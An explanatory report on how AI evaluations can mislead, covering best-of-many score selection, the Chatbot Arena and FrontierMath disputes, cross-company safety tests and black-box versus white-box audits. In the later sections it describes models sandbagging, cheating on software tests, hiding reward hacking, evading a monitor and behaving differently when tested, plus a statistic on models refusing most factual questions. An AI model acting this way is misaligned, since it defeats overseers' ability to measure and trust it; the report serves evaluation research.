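Selection also distorts a verdict when a developer makes many attempts at one test and reports only the best. Suppose each of ten variants of a model would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. On a test of 400 questions, chance typically moves each score up or down by about 2.3 percentage points (one standard deviation). The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the developer can expect to report about 73.5% rather than 70%.

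The lift from picking the best attempt grows slowly with the number of attempts, averaging 0.56 standard deviations for two, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. In percentage points, it is larger on short tests because they are noisier. It is smaller when the attempts tend to get the same questions right, because their scores then differ less. If the correlation between scores is 0.5, the best of ten gains about 1.09 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 if the scores are independent.

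A reader who knew there had been ten attempts could allow for them. Milgrom reaches a similar result for a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, but a buyer who knows how many facts there were assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown and discounts the product accordingly. Five good benchmark scores are much less impressive if the developer ran fifty benchmarks than if it ran five.

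### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Private selection became a public controversy at Chatbot Arena, a ranking of language models that began at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023 and is now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method converts the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

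*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that Arena let some companies test several anonymous variants at once and publish only the score they preferred. It counted 27 private variants tested between January and March 2025 by Meta, which was preparing to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 by Google. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images. The study found no private variants from academic laboratories. The paper acknowledges that several members of the team worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the same ranking.

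The size of the advantage is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. These figures seem inconsistent, because more variants should produce a larger gain.

They also experimented on the real ranking by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

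Arena disputed much of this. It said that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It estimated the real gain at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would disappear as new users voted. It also said that chance could explain the differences between the identical copies' scores, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It defended private testing as a way for developers to find their best model.

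Arena has the better case on the size of the effect. The margins of error on the identical copies were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. The best of ten identical copies would then gain about 16 points, and the best of 27 about 21. These rough figures are much closer to 11 than to 100.

A small gain can still change a ranking. Chance alone put one of the identical copies five places above the other, which supports Singh and colleagues' complaint. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. If the leading models are that close, 11 points can determine which one makes headlines but give a customer little information about which is better.

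When the variants really differ, some of the gain from selection is legitimate, because the developer finds a model that voters like more. But voters' tastes are not the same as general quality, and customers may not get the model that voters judged. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, Meta acknowledged using a Llama 4 chatbot optimised for the ranking, and the ordinary version, Maverick, did significantly worse. New votes on the optimised version would not have revealed that difference.

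### What Arena changed

Arena has since adopted some of the critics' proposals but not the main one. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to strictly limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, still let providers test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its score had settled. The later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps those rules.

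Arena's rules now openly allow providers to test multiple variants, which partly answers the complaint that only favoured companies knew they could do this. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired from voting. If a developer lists a model on Arena shortly before general release, it must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if that proves false. This rule deals with the problem that Llama 4 exposed.

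Arena also marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. How well this works depends on whether the score still counts the votes from before release. Suppose a model enters the ranking with 3,000 votes and a score that selection has raised by 11 points. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the old ones, about 6.6 of those points remain, and reducing them to 1 point takes 30,000 new votes. A score based only on the new votes would not be inflated by selection, but it would be noisier at first.

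Arena now earns money from companies it ranks. It began selling evaluations to AI developers in September 2025 and promised in LMArena's *New Product* to judge all models by the same method. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations, and The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported annualised revenue of $100 million by June. This does not show that Arena favours its customers, but it makes a full public record of private tests more valuable, because outsiders could use the record to check.

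### How much hidden selection a lead can survive

Even when nobody publishes the number of attempts, an evaluator can calculate how many would make a lead unconvincing. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, did this for the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on fixed benchmarks. Of 394 cases in which a model from one provider ranked just above a model from another, 391 had leads too small to be statistically convincing even if the leading provider had made only one attempt.

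Whether the other three leads were convincing depended on what was assumed about hidden attempts. The third-ranked model's lead was no longer convincing if its provider had chosen the best of three variants. The top model's lead was 2.61 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). Under one assumption about how similar the variants were, that lead remained convincing with a dozen or so hidden attempts but not with 20. On a later version of the ranking, the fourth-placed model had a lead of 3.01 standard errors, which remained convincing with 27 hidden attempts.

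The size of the correction depends heavily on how similar the variants are. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related variants required the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones. The number of attempts is therefore not enough to determine the correction, and an outsider cannot measure the similarity of models that the developer never released. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask for the number of candidates and for a record showing that the provider fixed the set before seeing any results. Their calculation does not cover a company that keeps making new variants in response to its scores. They also suggest confirming the winner on fresh data, which works without knowing how many variants lost.

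Their method has an advantage in fairness because the evaluator doesn't have to accuse anyone. An evaluator can report that a lead would disappear if the developer had tried more than three variants, and invite the developer to show that it tried three or fewer.

### When silence may count against a developer

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that an unpublished safety result is bad, asks the developer for it and gets no answer. How much the evaluator should raise that estimate depends on how much more likely a developer with something to hide is to stay silent than one with nothing to hide.

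| Situation | Chance of silence if the result is good | Chance of silence if the result is bad | Chance that the result is bad, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing is easy | 10% | 70% | 64% |
| Lawyers block most requests | 80% | 90% | 22% |

The refusal is strong evidence in the first case but barely changes the evaluator's opinion in the second. Before counting silence against a developer, an evaluator should therefore ask what a developer with a good result would have done in the same position.

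Secrecy often has an innocent reason, such as the cost of disclosure. Kevin Smith's lecture covers a model, due to Robert Verrecchia and others, in which disclosing any news, good or bad, costs the firm something, for example because rivals learn from it. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs the equivalent of 10 points, firms below 20 stay silent and the market correctly infers that their average quality is 10. These firms are silent because of the cost, but they are still worse than average. If the cost reaches 50 points, nobody discloses and the market learns nothing from silence. A legal ban has the same effect, which is why a commander's silence about classified intelligence is poor evidence of guilt.

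A firm sometimes even has reason to hide good news because, as the lecture explains, the news may encourage competitors to produce more or enter the market. A developer that discovers a cheap way to train a better model would have this reason, so an evaluator should not take its silence about training methods as a sign of failure. The developer would have much less excuse for hiding a passed safety test, because it could report the result without revealing how it built the model.

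Companies are also more open than the simplest theory predicts. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, perhaps to earn a reputation for candour or to avoid being sued for concealing it. OpenAI similarly told METR about incidents in which its model had tried to conceal misbehaviour. If developers in a field usually report their bad results, an evaluator has less reason to assume that a silent developer is hiding something.

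An evaluator should therefore rarely treat silence as the worst possible result. In the example where evidence existed half the time, the correct estimate for a silent developer was 0.41, and an estimate of 0 would have been unfair to the 500 developers that had no evidence. An evaluator might choose a harsher estimate to push developers into testing, which is reasonable when the test is cheap and the danger is serious. If only the largest companies can afford the test, the same policy penalizes small developers for their size.

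Before drawing any conclusion, the evaluator should ask for a specific result, explain how a refusal will affect the verdict, and offer to receive the result in confidence or in part. A developer with an innocent reason for secrecy can usually accept one of these options, so refusing both is much stronger evidence than not answering a request for "all relevant data". The offer should cover the result itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that publishing only the fact that an assessment took place tells outsiders nothing about its findings and could create a false sense of security.

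Drawing conclusions from silence calls for more restraint when the judged party is a person. In American criminal trials, jurors may not treat a defendant's refusal to testify as evidence of guilt, even when the inference would be reasonable, because the prosecution has to prove its case. A company that wants permission to release a model has no comparable claim to protection, and neither did Eritrea when it refused to explain the Mekele bombing to the claims commission. But a contract might forbid an engineer at the company from talking about a failed test, and her silence is then evidence about the company's policy, not about what she did.

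## Testing a system without the developer's knowledge of how to run it

Even if a developer shares all its test results, an evaluator can misjudge the model by running it badly. Elicitation means getting a system to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training.

The purpose of a test determines who suffers from poor elicitation. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of tasks when someone runs it well, but an outside evaluator gets only 30%. If the tasks are office work and the score goes into a product comparison, the developer loses customers it deserved. If the tasks are steps towards a biological weapon and the evaluator's threshold for concern is 50%, the model passes, and the public bears the risk once someone more skilful uses it.

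The developer's motives differ in the same way. Before a product comparison it will gladly send the evaluator advice, but before a test for hazardous abilities it has a reason to let the evaluator struggle. Low scores on hazard tests therefore need more support than high ones, because the failure may be the evaluator's own. (A model that recognises a test and does badly on purpose is a separate problem.)

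### Why one model gets many scores

A model's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. A model that solves a problem on 20% of its attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts about 67% of the time, since 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. Counting a single correct answer as a success is reasonable if the user can tell which answer is right, as with a program that either works or crashes, but misleading if the user would have to guess.

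The harness also affects the score. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 by itself and 91.9 in "ultra mode", which hands parts of the work to other agents. The older GPT-5.5 scored 88.0, so ultra mode added 3.1 points, almost four times the 0.8-point gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

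The developer's own harness isn't always the best one. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, agents compete to make the training of a small language model more efficient. Kimi K3's best result with a harness called prime-agent closed 52.2% of the gap that the contest measures, compared with 45.8% with kimi-code, its developer's harness. The two runs were almost level after 24 hours, though, so luck or running time may explain the difference.

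Outsiders also have much smaller computing budgets. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times more computing power than the public does.

An outside evaluator may not be testing the model they selected. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. Someone who tested Opus 5.5's hacking skills through ordinary access would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8.

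When a model refuses a task, evaluators can't tell whether it could have done it. Anthropic can avoid this problem in its own tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, which the company used to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. But outsiders have to take the results on trust. In *Both Columns, One Vendor*, Maier (2026) objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check its comparison of Opus 5.5 with the previous model, though Maier does not accuse the company of dishonesty about the new one.

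### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over elicitation concerns FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. It contains 300 research-level problems that can take experts hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 could solve about 25% of them, far more than other models. Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%, Dataconomy (2025) reported.

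Both scores are now out of date. Models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, according to *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026) by the writer Benjamin Todd.

OpenAI and outside testers offered several explanations for the gap, including a difference in how much computing the model used. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model do far more computing on each problem. OpenAI had also published a lower figure, which matched Epoch's result.

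Another explanation was that the two companies had tested different models. The ARC Prize Foundation had tested o3 before its release. BusinessGhana quotes the foundation as saying that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised the public version for speed and real-world use.

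Epoch also pointed out that the set of problems had changed, from 180 in November 2024 to 290 in February 2025. The change cannot explain the whole gap if the larger set included the smaller one. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. Even if o3 had failed all 110 new problems, it would have scored 45 out of 290, or about 15.5%.

Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much each cause contributed, but both scores may well have been accurate. Epoch's 10% was more useful to customers because it described the model they could use. The 25% was more useful to anyone worried about how quickly AI was advancing, because it showed what OpenAI could already do with enough computing power. The headline was unfair to customers who took it as a description of the product. Epoch treated OpenAI fairly by publishing possible innocent explanations alongside its lower score.

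A smaller model, o3-mini, showed a similar gap. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when told to use a Python tool, but it scored 11% in Epoch's own harness. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* cites this as evidence that elicitation matters. It also notes that the score OpenAI reported on the hardest problems was close to the overall score, whereas Epoch found that o3-mini, at a medium reasoning setting, did much better on the easiest ones. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a weaker harness lowers every score by the same proportion.

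OpenAI knew more than Epoch AI about how to run o3, and it also knew more than its competitors about the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions, owns them, and has the questions and solutions for all but 50. The public learned of OpenAI's funding only when OpenAI announced o3's record. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open about the relationship.

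A developer that has seen the questions can raise its score without training on them, by using them to choose the best prompts, tools and budget. OpenAI owns the questions, but that does not show that it trained o3 on them. The 50 held-out questions offer only a rough check. If a model's true accuracy is 25%, chance alone will often produce a gap of several percentage points between its scores on those 50 questions and on the other 250. The gap would have to exceed about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The check could therefore expose wholesale memorisation but would probably miss a modest advantage.

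### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both relaxed some of the safety filters that operate outside the models. Relations between the companies were strained. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in the month they published the results, alleging that OpenAI had breached its terms of service.

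Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report Anthropic's half of the exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, including drug recipes and plans for terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

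OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following their operator's instructions when users tried to override them. They were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On tests of factual accuracy without web access, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models answered more questions correctly but also made up more false answers.

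Anthropic's unfamiliarity with OpenAI's models distorted some of these results. Anthropic ran the models in a text-only harness built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts. Typically, a model said it was using a tool and then stopped before doing so. The harness also did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which may have hurt o3 and o4-mini most. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with Anthropic's tools.

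This handicap could make OpenAI's models look safer than they were. In one test, a model had to do an ordinary task while carrying out a harmful one without a monitor noticing. Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, and so looked more dangerous. But Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how well each model could work with Anthropic's tools.

OpenAI's tests were distorted both against Claude and in its favor. The automatic grader made more mistakes about Claude, which often refused harmful requests tactfully and was marked as having complied. After checking many answers by hand, OpenAI concluded that these mistakes explained most of the gap on one jailbreak test. But testers had developed some of the attacks by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, so Claude may have resisted them partly because it had different weaknesses.

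Treating the models identically also put OpenAI's at a disadvantage. They accept a "developer message", an extra level of instructions that Claude lacked, and OpenAI left it out to make the comparison more direct. In a test where the model played a maths tutor who must not give away answers, adding this message raised GPT-4.1's score above 0.75 and o3's above 0.98. Businesses that build on these models can use the feature, so the comparison understated how well the models would perform for them.

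OpenAI wrote that differences in access and familiarity make exact comparisons "difficult to do fairly", so the exercise is more reliable as evidence that particular behaviours exist. A clumsy test harness does not excuse GPT-4.1 giving detailed help with a terrorist attack, for example. The companies also exchanged results before publication, which gave each a chance to correct misunderstandings, and both published unflattering findings about their own models.

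### American tests of Chinese models

In autumn 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that CAISI used 19 benchmarks and found DeepSeek's models behind the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task.

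The US government had a stake in the outcome. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, announced the results with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". He called the Chinese models "adversary AI". This gives outsiders more reason to check the measurements, though it does not make them wrong.

Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, objected on its blog that CAISI had developed some of the benchmarks with other federal agencies, which makes independent checks harder. That is a real drawback, although keeping test questions private also stops developers from training on them. The blog also complained that CAISI had not explained how it tested for Chinese Communist Party narratives. This seems overstated, since CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking refers readers to a methods section in the DeepSeek report. A more basic problem is that a test for Chinese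 Communist Party narratives cannot show whether American models repeat the US government's narratives.

Elicitation may also have favoured the American models. Their developers have given CAISI access before release and can advise it on how to run them. A Chinese model might score lower only because its developer has no such relationship with CAISI. This would be unfair to the developer and could lead the US government to underestimate the hazardous abilities of a rival's models.

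CAISI's later reports make such problems easier to spot. In 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about 8 months behind the leading American models. It stated the reasoning level at which each model ran, and two of its nine benchmarks used questions that it described as held out and uncontaminated. The results did not all favor American models, since CAISI found DeepSeek V4 more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, CAISI left space for the developer's scores beside its own so that readers could see any gap like the one over o3, but Z.ai had published no cybersecurity scores.

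### Three rules for comparing models

An evaluator who compares models has to decide what to keep equal. The invented scores below for models A and B show that this choice can determine the winner.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Whom the rule serves best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same set-up for both, built around model A | 60% | 48% | Users who will run the models in that set-up |
| Each developer's best set-up | 64% | 70% | The developer being judged |
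| Equal elicitation effort, such as 40 hours on each | 62% | 62% | Competitors |

Using the same set-up for every model takes few resources and is easy to repeat. It suits a company that wants to use a new model in its existing software. But it can be unfair to competitors, because a set-up usually works best with the model it was designed for, as Anthropic's harness did with Claude.

If every model runs in its developer's best set-up, no developer can complain that the evaluator mishandled its model. Prime Intellect mostly does this, running Claude models in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex. But this approach favours developers who can afford large computing budgets, and customers may not be able to reproduce the results.

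Equal effort protects competitors from an evaluator who spends a month on one model and an afternoon on another. One way to measure effort is by money spent. The Decoder describes a METR metric that adds up the costs of running the AI, computing power for experiments and human labour. Equal spending can still produce unequal results if the evaluator already knows one model well. Asking every developer for a set-up guide before starting would reduce that advantage.

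The fairest way to compare products is probably to publish one score from a common set-up and another from the developer's best set-up, with the cost of each. If OpenAI's announcement had given both figures equal prominence, the o3 result would have misled fewer people.

A test for hazardous abilities needs a different approach, because the public needs to know what a skilled and determined person could get the model to do, regardless of how it ranks against other models. The evaluator should start from the developer's best set-up and keep trying to improve it. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the evaluator should also train the model further, since anyone who downloads it could do the same.

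### How METR reports what it could not elicit

No evaluator can try everything, so a fair report should state what the testing may have missed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR listed the help it had received, including the model's unhidden chain of thought and a version called "railfree". It also explained that excluding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of the longer tasks. METR's set had few such tasks to begin with. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only 5 of the 228 were designed to take 16 hours or more.

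METR also acknowledged that its prompts and task wording could affect how often a model cheats. Clearer instructions might have produced more honest attempts and a more useful score. METR based its conclusion that the model could not fully automate AI research on evidence from outside this test.

METR (2026) described its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 as "preliminary". METR had access to the model through Anthropic's API for 10 business days and tested its abilities on five tasks. The evaluation examined whether using the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said it had not assessed the model's alignment or checked whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

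Such limits are easily lost when someone else summarises the work. The executive summary of Anthropic's system card states that external testing "produced findings consistent with" the company's own conclusion about AI research, but doesn't mention that the testing was preliminary.

Evaluators will probably need more of these caveats. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. It would help if evaluators reported whether a model's score was still rising when they stopped testing, which METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol does not do. If the last doubling of the budget added ten percentage points, the model can probably do considerably better than its score. If it added nothing, more of the same effort is unlikely to help, though a better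 method still might.

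## What outside testing can show about hidden behaviour

A single success shows that a model can do something. Tests for misconduct are harder to interpret, because the evaluator usually hopes to report that something doesn't happen. A model may misbehave only once in many thousands of uses, or only in circumstances that no test reproduces. Privileged knowledge should matter most for such hidden behaviour, since insiders can examine the model's internals, its training data and its record in real use.

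### Ten thousand clean tests

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 10,000 tasks drawn at random from real use and sees no failure. The failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all show no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails in fewer than 3 uses out of 10,000. If people use the model ten million times a day, it could still fail up to 3,000 times a day.

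| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures allowed among ten million daily uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, where a drug may still cause a side effect that nobody in a trial suffered. An evaluator who published only "up to 3,000 failures a day" would be unfair to the developer, because that upper limit is compatible with no failures at all, but publishing only "no failures found" would mislead everybody else.

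The calculation also holds only if the evaluator notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If an automatic grader misses half of a model's failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*, or 6,000 failures a day in the example. In September 2026, OpenAI added a similar caution about its own results to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which now warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

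An outside evaluator is unlikely to run thirty million tests, but can learn more from a smaller number. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful response, even when the likelihood was tiny. The highest likelihood they found rose predictably as they tried more prompts, so they could forecast what would happen with up to a thousand times as many, such as going from 10,000 tests to ten million uses.

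Only some of these methods need insider access. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that models that look safe in tests would often produce harmful outputs at the scale of real use, but its method requires the model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour from prompts and responses alone. Its method worked on ten models with public weights and two frontier models, though the behaviour it measured was excessive use of computing resources, which is easier to measure than deceit. Low failure rates do not by themselves rule out black-box testing.

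### When the tests are unlike real use

A more serious weakness of the 3/*n* limit is that it applies only to situations like the ones tested. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which evaluators test a model on prompts with hardly any abusive language, but some users then write to it almost entirely in abusive language. The tests provide almost no evidence of how the model will treat those users.

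Suppose a model fails whenever a message has a certain feature, which appears in 1 of every 100,000 test prompts but in 1 of every 100 real messages. An evaluator who runs 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of never seeing the feature. If the model receives 10 million real messages a day, it will fail 100,000 times a day, more than thirty times the maximum the evaluator would estimate after seeing no failures. The developer could prevent this mistake by telling the evaluator what real messages look like, without revealing any design secrets.

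*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which the model itself may cause the difference. A company wants to release a coding assistant but thinks there is a 50% chance that it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. It assumes a misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time. After 1,000 tests with no insecure code, the odds that the assistant is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000.

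The reassurance depends almost entirely on the assumption that a misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time. If the rate were 0.01%, the same 1,000 clean tests would lower the probability of misalignment from 50% to only about 47.5%. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code only outside tests, the clean results would not lower the probability at all. Kovařík and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected an emissions test and switched the engine to a cleaner mode. Regulators would have learned nothing about the cars' emissions on the road by repeating that test.

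### The 2024 argument for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access cannot support a rigorous audit. They pointed out that there are too many possible inputs to test, and that an evaluator who sees only outputs can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, for example, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it. A developer who knows which tests are coming can also correct the answers to those tests without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because language models' explanations often do not match the reasoning that produced their answers.

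White-box access lets an evaluator retrain the model and search for failures more effectively. An evaluator with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to guide the search instead of guessing.

Looking inside a model can also provide evidence that a behaviour is absent, which is the task black-box testing does worst. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With black-box tests, the auditor can only collect conversations in which it did not. If nobody can tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the auditor has much better reason to think the model will not treat the two differently.

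Outside-the-box access mostly helps evaluators decide where to look. With the developer's internal test results, they can concentrate on what the developer didn't test. If they learn that an unrepresentative group of people rated the model's answers during training, they know which biases to test for. Training data can reveal the source of a fault. For example, researchers who searched widely used public datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

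Casper and colleagues drew these conclusions from a survey of techniques, not from an experiment comparing teams with different levels of access to the same model. Some of their strongest evidence on attacks came from systems that interpret images. They acknowledged that black-box attacks could be competitive with white-box ones on language models, and that methods for reading a model's internals were still immature.

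Within weeks, mathbabe (2024), an auditor whose company does black-box audits, disagreed with the paper in *Black box auditing is fine*. She was unimpressed by its list of limitations and thought it showed what happens when academics write about work done mostly outside universities. She has a point when the question is about outputs. To find out whether a hiring program rejects more women than equally qualified men, an auditor can submit matched applications and count the rejections. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* likewise argues that the results of such queries accurately reflect how a system would behave in practice. That is true of a hiring program that processes every application the same way, but it may not hold for a model that behaves differently under rare conditions or when it recognises a test.

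### Auditing games

Researchers can test the 2024 claim by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who do not know what it is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the first well-known "auditing game" of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking (getting high marks in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and then to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

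AI agents have since played the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found that interpretability tools, which read a model's internals, and a search engine for its training data were key to winning. Interpretability requires white-box access and searching the training data requires outside-the-box access, so this result supports both halves of Casper and colleagues' argument.

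Four teams are too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed. Three of the four succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The teams were also never given a model without hidden behaviour, whereas a real evaluator has to consider that possibility.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a blue team work out which models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. A red team had prepared five models. Two did worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password, and three were benign. The red team could give any of the five odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

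| Phase | What the blue team could do | Time | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Read transcripts, try different prompts, examine activations | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| Two | Also train the models further | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In phase one, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly, while tossing a coin for each would get 2.5 right on average. It missed a sandbagger and accused all three benign models, largely because it relied on transcripts and prompts, and the benign models' odd habits looked suspicious. Examining activations exposed one sandbagger but also raised false alarms. If these had been real products, three honest developers would have been accused of cheating. An evaluator who finds strange behaviour should therefore be slow to call it deceit, even with access to the model's internals.

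Further training was the most useful method. Training on a single worked example of a correct answer restored every sandbagger to full performance. It sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. But an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can still protect the public by training it on a few correct answers and reporting the higher score, without accusing anyone of sandbagging.

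Taylor and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the numbers, because one blue team examined ten models across this game and an easier trial. Black-box methods mostly worked in the trial, where the red team made only a token effort. The red team also directly trained models to sandbag, as a dishonest developer might. Sandbagging that arose by accident could be easier to find, particularly if the model reasoned about it in writing, or harder if the model adapted to the investigation.

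### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

People cannot play an auditing game again once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent instead and gave it many more models to examine. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, including flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, varying how the model learned the behaviour and how strongly they trained it not to confess.

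The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing varied inputs | 58.0% |
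| Asking the model to write the user's next message, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. They worked because a second model produced many different inputs on the agent's behalf. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, and the agent often ignored them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

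White-box tools helped only with easier targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse. Part of the trouble was that models altered to be more "honest" often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

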